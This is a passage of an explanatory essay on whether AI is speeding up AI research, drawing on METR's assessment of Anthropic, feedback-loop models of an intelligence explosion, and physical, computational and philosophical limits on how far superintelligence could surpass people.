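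The evidence on data is mixed. Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress reduces the need for data, while others argue that most of it consists of better data. Filtering the text used in pretraining seems to give a one-time boost. Developers can more easily keep producing the tasks used in later training, and AI systems could help design them. A shortage of data would therefore probably matter most for abilities that a computer can't easily check, such as judging which research to pursue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will speed up progress on easily checked tasks first, while what they call "taste" and "vision" lag behind.

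They also expect growth spurts, because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. If AI can improve only some training processes, progress might accelerate and then stall once the other processes account for most of the cost.

### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic has published more of its own figures than most companies. Its contributors merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. In April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent six months earlier, although its own models made those ratings.

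None of these figures directly measures how much faster research is going. Producing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, because researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates that if the code is as good as it used to be, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree.

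Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the survey's fourfold gain very unlikely if taken literally. Such a gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if it gave up AI assistance and its technical staff instead got four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the way it divided up the possible answers.

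People seem to overestimate AI's benefit when they think about speed. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) suspects even these estimates may be too high.

A more demanding test is whether AI systems can do a whole research project. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit what Anthropic's staff told METR later that year. The staff said AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, not by making its own contributions.

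### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined data that AI companies normally keep secret: benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in training, figures for training computation and for spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about fifteen staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

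METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate varies even more with the choice of method, as Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. Overall, METR thinks progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

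Such a sudden bend might result from the index's selection of tasks, which favours work that is easy to check, but it can't result from the index's arbitrary units. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

The acceleration is harder to see in public data. The best score by any developer on Epoch's public index has kept rising at a nearly constant rate. METR's estimate also depends on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single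 jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped to start it in late 2025, but Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that these can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. The guess is very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

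In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

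METR also looked for possible bottlenecks that might stop further progress over the next twelve months. It found no significant ones in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. But its view of them changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in the conclusion.

The finding matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development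 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also defended the redactions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

The redactions make it hard for the public to judge METR's findings. METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. But the published evidence for the speed-up is much stronger than the evidence that AI caused it, and only the claim about AI's role bears on recursive self-improvement.

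### How much extra labour would double the pace?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling is more impressive than it sounds. She infers the amount of labour behind progress from its pace. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

Overall progress comes from more training computation and better algorithms. Suppose each used to add seven points a year to a company's score. If the yearly total doubles from 14 to 28 while computation still adds seven, algorithms must add 21, so algorithmic progress is three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, as in the middle column of the earlier table, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or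 four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, equivalent to every researcher at Anthropic working ten times as fast, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

This is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that the staff reported, but METR gave those reports little weight, so the agreement is weak support. The answer also depends heavily on how well labour replaces chips. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about six times the labour if labour replaces chips easily (left-hand column), but no amount of labour would be enough if it replaces them badly (right-hand column). So if AI labour did cause most of the doubling, the worst version of the chip bottleneck can't be right, at least at present.

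The conclusion that has attracted most attention, from Cotra's subtitle, is that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. She calls this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that each new model will speed up research by more than the last, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It also assumes that experiments and data won't become the main constraint, and that progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to the rest of research and then to nearly all intellectual work. METR's data support at most the first step, and METR reports additional uncertainty about broader and less well-specified tasks.

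Other extrapolations give somewhat later dates. thezvi quotes one by Benjamin Todd, in which Anthropic's automation figures imply that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote in September 2026 that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Forecasters have so far underestimated the pace. In August 2025, a panel of experts and a panel of superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. Their median estimates were 20 per cent and 8 per cent respectively. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. About a year later, Anthropic's progress had probably doubled.

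### A faster pace, or a pace that keeps rising?

The doubling at Anthropic could be a single increase, like a car going from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour and staying there, or part of the continuing rise that an intelligence explosion requires.

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop can produce a lasting increase in the pace of progress without an explosion. If the loop has a strength of ½, each point of progress from people and new chips leads to another half point through AI's help with research. That half point leads to another quarter, and so on, for a total of two points. Progress speeds up as the loop takes effect, then settles at twice the pace it would otherwise have had. For any constant strength G below 1, the final pace is 1/(1 − G) times the pace without the loop, provided that staff and chips keep growing as before.

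| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| Above 1 | Keeps rising |

This helps in judging the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published six weeks before METR's report. Using the same model, Naam, a science fiction writer and technology forecaster, concluded that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2. He argued that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. He still expected very rapid progress, and admitted that he might be underestimating AI, as many forecasters had before him.

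A loop as weak as Naam's would eventually raise the pace by no more than a quarter. That is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate, unless something other than AI caused most of the speed-up. It does fit the bottom of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the difference. The estimates conflict less with Naam's main conclusion than with his number. If AI had caused the whole doubling, and the pace had already settled, the loop's strength would be ½. The 9 per cent gain per point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated gives a strength of about 0.6, and both figures are well short of 1.

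The strength of the loop may change, though. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The next step will probably do at least as much. Small changes in strength matter more near the threshold. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the eventual pace from 2 times to 2.5 times, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 5 times to 10 times.

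The published data can't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising. METR compared the average pace before October 2025 with the average after it, and a year is too short to distinguish the two possibilities. Successive estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5 and then 1.9. But METR attributes the last increase to the inclusion of newer, unreleased models, and its confidence interval covers all three figures. METR also says its estimate might be too low, one reason being signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

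The next year or two should be more informative. If Anthropic's pace has settled, its index will rise about as much in the year to October 2027 as in the year before. It will rise clearly more if the loop is sustaining itself, even with the company's staff and chips growing no faster than now.

Anthropic has since taken steps that could blur this comparison. In an essay of 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. He announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. He also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's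 dates. If a compulsory wait became law and developers obeyed it, no generation could be shorter than the wait. Slower progress in 2027 might then result from the new rules and be poor evidence of the loop's strength.

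## How far above human ability could a plateau lie?

A common argument against an intelligence explosion is that every feedback loop saturates. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on LessWrong, collects examples. Teachers train the next generation of teachers, but teaching hasn't improved without end. Better chips run the software engineers use to design new chips, but this hasn't led to runaway progress in chip design. Smartphone sales grew explosively until the market was full, and an invasive species spreads quickly until it covers the available territory. The Earth still exists in its current form after billions of years, so no self-reinforcing process in its history can have run completely out of control.

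AI ability will almost certainly level off somewhere, but that level could be very high. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb also levels off, once the exploding core flies apart, and the invasive species stops only after it has taken over the whole territory. Some of the other loops were too weak to take off. The essay imagines a manufacturer who spends $5 million on a process that saves $300,000 a year, which takes more than 16 years to pay back. That loop fails at the first step, so we can't use it to estimate how high a stronger one would go.

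Ord lists six things that might set the height of the plateau: the limits of intelligence itself, of intelligence per unit of resource, of the hardware paradigm, of the algorithmic paradigm and of training data, and any weakness in the first AI system that makes the process stall early. To judge the claim about the plateau's height, we need to know what determines each limit and whether it is related to human ability.

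### What physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, this comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

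Nobody knows how much computing the brain does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating it, such as counting the signals that pass between neurons. Most of his estimates fell between 10^13 and 10^17 arithmetic operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain's performance, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10^21.

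An arithmetic operation on an ordinary computer erases many bits. If it erases 100, an ideal machine running on 20 watts could do about 7 × 10^19 operations a second, roughly 70,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. The factor ranges from 700 to 7 million across his main range. On the same assumption, the brain would be close to Landauer's limit only if it did several times 10^19 operations a second, hundreds of times the top of that range. A computer that never erased anything could in theory use less energy per operation than the ideal machine.

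The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a much higher limit in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how many steps it can take each second. If one kilogram of matter turned its entire mass into energy for computing, it could take about 5 × 10^50 steps a second. The matter would be hundreds of millions of degrees hot, so this figure is only an upper bound.

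| System | Power | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 20 watts | 10^15 |
| Nvidia's H100 chip (2022) | 700 watts | 10^15 |
| Ideal machine that erases 100 bits per operation | 20 watts | 7 × 10^19 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | its whole mass | 5 × 10^50 |

The H100 uses 35 times as much power as the brain for the same number of operations, and more than two million times as much energy per operation as the ideal machine. Ord counts the hardware paradigm as a separate ceiling because even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. But a machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts. A one-gigawatt power station supplies as much power as fifty million brains use. On Carlsmith's central estimate, machines could do far more computing than any person even if chips stopped improving today.

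*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that growth will flatten once AI reaches our level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". Its first reason is that Moore's law is running out. But the size of atoms and the heat from chips limit Moore's law, and neither is related to how much people know. "A magnitude" is also a wide margin, since a system with ten times as much knowledge as the best human experts would be far above them.

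The supply of energy and matter sets the next ceiling. The Sun gives off about as much power as 2 × 10^25 brains use, which is more than two million billion brains for every person alive. Using much of that power would take enormous construction work but would not require leaving the solar system. Ord points out that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and that growth beyond the solar system would be slow and cubic. A civilization that spreads in all directions at a constant speed reaches a volume proportional to the cube of the time, so in twice the time it reaches eight times as much matter. Doubling its resources takes another 26 years after 100 years of expansion, and another 260 years after 1,000.

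Exponential growth cannot continue for long on such a supply. Distance would also slow the thinking of any mind that spanned many stars, because a message takes a century to cross 100 light-years. A mind with the resources of a galaxy might be more intelligent than one with the resources of a star, but Ord expects that it would take a very long time to develop.

### What more computing power can't buy

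These limits leave room for far more computing than brains can do, but more computing doesn't always bring more ability. Some tasks have a perfect score, and people have already reached it in a few. Any careful child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could at best draw against that child. In Connect Four, the first player can always force a win, so a superintelligence that moved second would lose to anyone who had learned the solution. In rock, paper, scissors, nobody can do better than chance against an opponent who chooses at random.

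Prediction is limited in a different way, because small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems such as the atmosphere. If the errors in a weather forecast double every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by ten days, and a million times more precisely by twenty. Each further day requires doubling the precision again, however intelligent the forecaster is. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the real atmosphere grow faster at small scales than at large ones, so forecasts may be limited to a few weeks however precise the measurements are. A superintelligence might therefore forecast the weather only a little further ahead than people do, though it could still be far better at designing buildings and crops that survive a wide range of weather.

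Some problems are hard because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a delivery firm has to make a series of yes-or-no decisions, and the only way to find the best combination is to try them all. Every extra decision doubles the number of combinations. A computer a thousand times as fast can handle about ten more decisions in the same time, and one a million times as fast can handle about twenty more. Even going from Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed to Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter would add only about 119 decisions.

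In practice, the firm would be happy with a very good plan instead of the best one. Genewein and colleagues note that such limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods tend to do well with far less computing. Also, nobody has proved that these problems have no fast solution. Many computer scientists believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed for a standard class of hard problems grows exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. If one is correct, some of these problems are easier than most experts thought.

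Experiments also take time. To find out whether a drug taken at fifty prevents dementia at seventy, a researcher has to wait twenty years, unless the disease has an earlier sign or a simulation can replace the patients. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate living organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to avoid all such waiting. Chemical reactions have fixed rates, and building things takes time, energy and materials. A more intelligent researcher would choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but even an optimal reasoner has to gather information.

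Other limits come from logic. No program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. But this limit applies to people as well, so it doesn't reduce how far a machine could surpass them.

The height of the plateau would therefore vary by task. An AI system at the limits of intelligence itself might barely beat people at weather forecasting and draw with them at noughts and crosses, while being far ahead in engineering or mathematics. Genewein and colleagues admit that known limits seldom settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Recursive self-improvement could also stop at a ceiling well below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord says that writers on the subject sometimes assume it would stop only at those limits, and so picture the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

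### One S-curve or a stack of them?

The algorithmic paradigm sets one of the lower ceilings. Ord suggests that the best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the best possible use of the same computing power. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's method of training a large network on human text and then refining it isn't enough even for human-level AI without additions such as the ability to keep learning. This ceiling could therefore be below human ability in some respects. How much it matters depends on whether a better method replaces the current one when progress with it stops.

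In Kurzweil's view, each technology follows an S-curve, and as it flattens, a new technology starts a steeper one, so overall progress remains exponential. Computing has already been through several such changes, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He bases this view on his law of accelerating returns, which he restated in *Kurzweil's Law* (2004).

New generations of technology don't always keep raising performance. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post about S-curves, attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of technology, beginning with propellers and turbojets. The record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* suggests that Kurzweil may have picked examples that fit his law, since many technologies haven't followed it.

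Modis thinks all of history follows a single S-curve. He grouped turning points, from the Big Bang to the internet, into 28 milestones of roughly equal importance. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If two milestones are equally important, the one followed by half the wait must have added twice the complexity. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) fitted both a logistic and an exponential curve to the resulting complexity values. The logistic put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078, while the exponential put five of them between 2009 and 2021. He saw none in those years and concluded that the pace of change had peaked.

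Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone. That was ten years earlier than the logistic had predicted for the next milestone and fourteen years later than the exponential had. He kept the logistic but refitted it to 14 milestones of human history, starting with the domestication of fire. The refitted curve predicts the next milestone around 2050 to 2052.

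Modis's evidence for a single S-curve is weak. The dates come from a list of 128 events, some supplied by Nobel laureates and 25 by ChatGPT, and another compiler might have chosen different ones. Modis reports that the trend was purely exponential until the Renaissance, so the bend depends mainly on the last six milestones. He also concedes that recent events seem more important to people than distant ones, which could make history seem to accelerate when it doesn't. This problem also affects Kurzweil's reading of the same milestones. Even a correct curve for the pace of human history would not show how capable a machine can become.

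According to *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014), Modis's S-curve for computers levels off at least 25 powers of ten below Kurzweil's prediction. Kurzweil has the stronger case on computing hardware, where one technology has replaced another several times. But his law doesn't guarantee the next replacement, and the limits that Landauer and Lloyd found would eventually end these replacements.

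*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that all exponentials eventually flatten, but argues that no one can tell when. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters have expected the same of growth in solar power, but both trends continued. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next AI model's time horizon was well off their curve.

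For a trend that nobody understands, the post recommends assuming that it will continue for about as long as it already has. If the present run of AI progress began in 2019, the rule gives it another seven years, with a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two. Counting from the release of GPT-4 in 2023 raises that chance to 40 per cent. The rule predicts how long a trend will last, but the height of the plateau depends on how much progress is made in that time. Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate that effective computing power has been growing tenfold a year. Seven more years at that rate would multiply it by ten million, though nobody knows how much more capable that would make AI systems.

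### Could the ceiling lie near human level?

It would be a coincidence if the size of atoms or the chaos of the atmosphere stopped AI just above the level of the best humans. Training data is a more plausible cause of a plateau there, because people produce so much of it. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicts that human writing will be of little use for taking AI past human ability. Ord adds that the available data leave out much of what people know, especially what they can't put into words. For example, a master chef may be unable to explain how she seasons a dish, so an AI couldn't learn it by reading.

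AI systems can get past this limit if they can produce better data than they learned from. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, did this by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search looked further ahead and often found better ones. Training then taught the network to choose those moves without the search, which gave the next search a better starting point. The program needed only rules that determined who had won, not examples of human games.

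Few fields have such rules. Self-improvement needs a signal that still separates better work from worse once the work is beyond human ability, and nobody knows how to provide one for intelligence in general. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. A history teacher can mark students who know less than she does, but may be unable to tell whether an essay by a far better historian is brilliant or wrong. In fields where human judgement is the only test, AI ability could plateau not far above that of the best human judges.

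Genewein and colleagues also discuss the hypothesis that systems trained on human ideas face an "abstraction barrier", meaning they can recombine those ideas but can't form fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a model trained only on writing from before Newton could work out general relativity. Such a barrier might keep individual systems near human level, but they think large groups of systems could still far surpass that level.

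Self-improvement could also stall early, close to human level, because it would start there. If the gain halved with each new system, the last one would be only slightly better than its human designers. Ord suggests that a system might also become too large and complicated to improve easily. Large computer programs often have this problem, since fixing one fault can create another. Two AI systems with different starting designs could then stall at different levels, so one company's plateau would not show where another's must be.

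*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* raises a more general possibility, that intelligence gets much harder to increase beyond the human level. The author compares this to spaceflight. Rockets can just about reach orbit from Earth, but reaching orbit from even a moderately larger planet would be nearly impossible. Similarly, the number of facts to keep in mind and the subtlety of their connections might grow too fast for any mind to get far ahead of ours.

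One reader of the essay pointed out that Go is a good test of this idea. People had played the game for thousands of years, yet the best professionals were still far below the maximum. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The next year AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from playing itself, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. But superhuman play can still have gaps. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that other software had found.

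The essay's author replied that computers surpass people by a huge margin at multiplying large numbers and by a smaller one at Go. Perhaps the margin keeps shrinking as problems become more open-ended. AI systems have now produced results that mathematicians had not in research mathematics, which is more open-ended than Go. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computers, and hundreds of other manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs.

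This is strong evidence against a ceiling just below the best mathematicians, but weaker evidence that a plateau would lie far above them. Some problems remain open because few people have worked on them, so solving one may take speed and patience more than superior insight. A computer can also check a proof, just as it can score a game of Go. The evidence therefore comes mostly from fields where the evaluation problem is mildest, and it leaves open how far AI could surpass people at judging a historical argument or running a government.

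Human biology gives no reason to expect a ceiling at our level either. Our brains are limited by the size of the birth canal, the energy we can get from food, and the speed of nerve signals, which is about 120 metres a second at most. One commenter on the essay, who worked at OpenAI, noted that much cleverer humans never evolved, so evolution doesn't show that they would have been no better. He also thought that the greatest scientists achieve more in a year than very good ones do in a lifetime, which would mean that extra ability still makes a large difference at the top of the human range. Some of that difference probably has other causes, because fame and funding tend to go to people who already have them.

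The height claim might be true even if no single AI system became cleverer than the best humans. The same commenter imagined a system exactly as good as the best person in every field, but running at 100 times human speed, in a million copies that share their memories. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. Thirty thousand such experts would do 300,000 years of work, which the million copies would match in about 26 hours. Copies with the same blind spots would accomplish less than this, and adding more copies could not shorten a twenty-year drug trial. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least when large groups of systems work together.

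By Carlsmith's central estimate, running the million copies on H100 chips would take about 70 gigawatts, roughly the output of seventy large nuclear reactors. Hardware as efficient as the brain would need 2 gigawatts to run them.

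## Could a system be so advanced that human concepts no longer describe it?

A million copies of the best human expert, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, would far surpass any of us, but we could still describe them as having plans, opinions and disagreements. Vinge called such minds "weakly superhuman" because they are only human-level minds running faster. He found it hard to say what "strong superhumanity" would be like, but expected it to be profoundly different.

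The opacity claim is about strong superhumanity, and it can mean several things. The *unpredictability claim* is that people couldn't predict what such a system would do, which is already true of chess programs' moves. The *missing-concepts claim* is that it would think with concepts no person could grasp. The *indescribability claim*, the boldest, is that none of our concepts would apply to it, and this claim may not make sense.

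### Predicting the result but not the moves

Vinge ran into the problem when he tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence. In his account, quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge later wrote that more and more science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set such fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future.

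An author can't work out exactly what a cleverer character would think of next without being just as clever. Yudkowsky accepts this in his reply on Arbital, a reference site he helped to found, but argues that we can still predict some things about a cleverer system. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's chess moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers played worse than it did, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. But they knew it would choose moves that helped it win, and they could be more confident that it would win as it became stronger.

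Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5 per cent chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same chances. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realised and your prospects are worse, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You therefore know something about Deep Blue that your forecasts of its moves leave out.

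This works only if we know what the player wants and that it is stronger than its opponent. When Deep Blue plays a copy of itself, nobody can predict which will win. If several superintelligences with conflicting goals competed, we might no longer be able to predict even the results. Chess also has only three possible results, which even a beginner can list. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. Nobody could write a similar list for a system free to act in the world.

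Observers can learn a lot about a system without knowing its goals. If explorers found a huge alien machine, they could guess that its pipes were made of metal because hard metal keeps its shape, and that its superconducting cables carried electricity efficiently. They could conclude that the builders were highly intelligent without knowing what the machine was for. But this reasoning only identifies means that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gathering energy, so the explorers still wouldn't know what the builders meant to do with the energy.

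In recursive self-improvement, an AI system that designed a more capable successor would be in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. It could not foresee exactly what the successor would do, so it would have to judge the design on general grounds, as they did.

The unpredictability claim is therefore true of any system that is much better than we are in a complex enough field, but it is a mild claim, since patients can't predict a surgeon's next cut either. It also assumes that the system has goals and pursues them well, so it doesn't support the idea that words like "goal" would stop applying.

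### Truths that no person could conceive

The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended something close to the missing-concepts claim in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argued against the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. He thought this "crazily self-important", at least at first sight, for creatures who are such a small part of the universe. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains that by "conceivable" Nagel means more than what people can conceive today. Someone who has never seen snow can learn what it is, so snow is possibly conceivable to them. Something is beyond us in Nagel's sense only if grasping it would take dramatically better mental faculties.

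To deny the thesis, we have to suggest that there are things we can't conceive, which requires very general concepts, such as existence or truth. Nagel's opponents defend the thesis by arguing that these general concepts apply no further than our specific concepts of the kinds of things that exist. On their view, the suggestion has no content.

Nagel answers with the example of people who have a permanent mental age of nine. There are mathematical truths they will never understand, though other people do. Suppose everyone were like this, and one of them wondered whether there were truths none of them could ever grasp. There would be, even though he couldn't give an example. We may be in the same position relative to some higher kind of mind.

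Edward objects that this only explains why Nagel's view is intuitive. He says Nagel's opponents know they are departing from common sense, and Nagel doesn't address their reasons. That is a fair criticism of Nagel's case as a whole, but the example does shift the burden of proof. His opponents now have to explain why general concepts reach further than specific ones for a world of nine-year-olds but not for us.

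Another philosopher, Colin McGinn, argued in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that some natural property of the brain produces consciousness, but that people will never grasp it. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property, just as much that people understand is closed to monkeys, and much that monkeys understand is closed to rats. McGinn thought neither introspection nor the senses could lead us to the link between brain and consciousness. In his view, introspection shows us only consciousness, the senses show us only the brain, and reasoning from what we perceive only gives us more physical concepts.

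The last step is doubtful. Physicists used reasoning to form the concept of a quantum state, which is unlike anything anyone has perceived, and McGinn can't easily show that no similar concept would help explain consciousness. His example also shows that we can refer to something, such as "the property that links brain and consciousness", without grasping what it is. So someone can consistently claim that a superintelligence would understand things we can't, because they can refer to those things without describing them. Since closure depends on the kind of mind, an AI system that formed concepts differently might not share our limits.

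### Could people understand anything that has an explanation?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that such limits exist. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something else, he thinks the suggestion amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural. With enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can run any program that any other computer can run. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way, and calls them "universal explainers".

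On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel disputed Deutsch's claim that human memory and speed are so easy to expand. He also cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans had the lowest level of literacy and couldn't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether Deutsch's theory would fail if these people couldn't explain quantum computing. Poor schooling or lack of interest might account for the result, so the objection isn't decisive. But it shows that Deutsch's claim is about what people could do in principle, and is compatible with enormous differences in what they can actually do.

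A commenter in the discussion of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes a better objection. Unlike a truly universal computer, people have limited memories and can't be completely reprogrammed, so there must be a limit to the theories they can entertain. AI systems would have a limit too, though perhaps a higher one.

Lifespan further limits what a person can understand. At one second per step, reading an explanation with a billion steps would take 32 years without sleep, and one with a trillion steps would take 32,000 years. If understanding a concept required first mastering 100,000 others, at a rate of one a day, the preparation would take about 270 years. In cases like these, a limit on quantity keeps a person from acquiring a concept at all.

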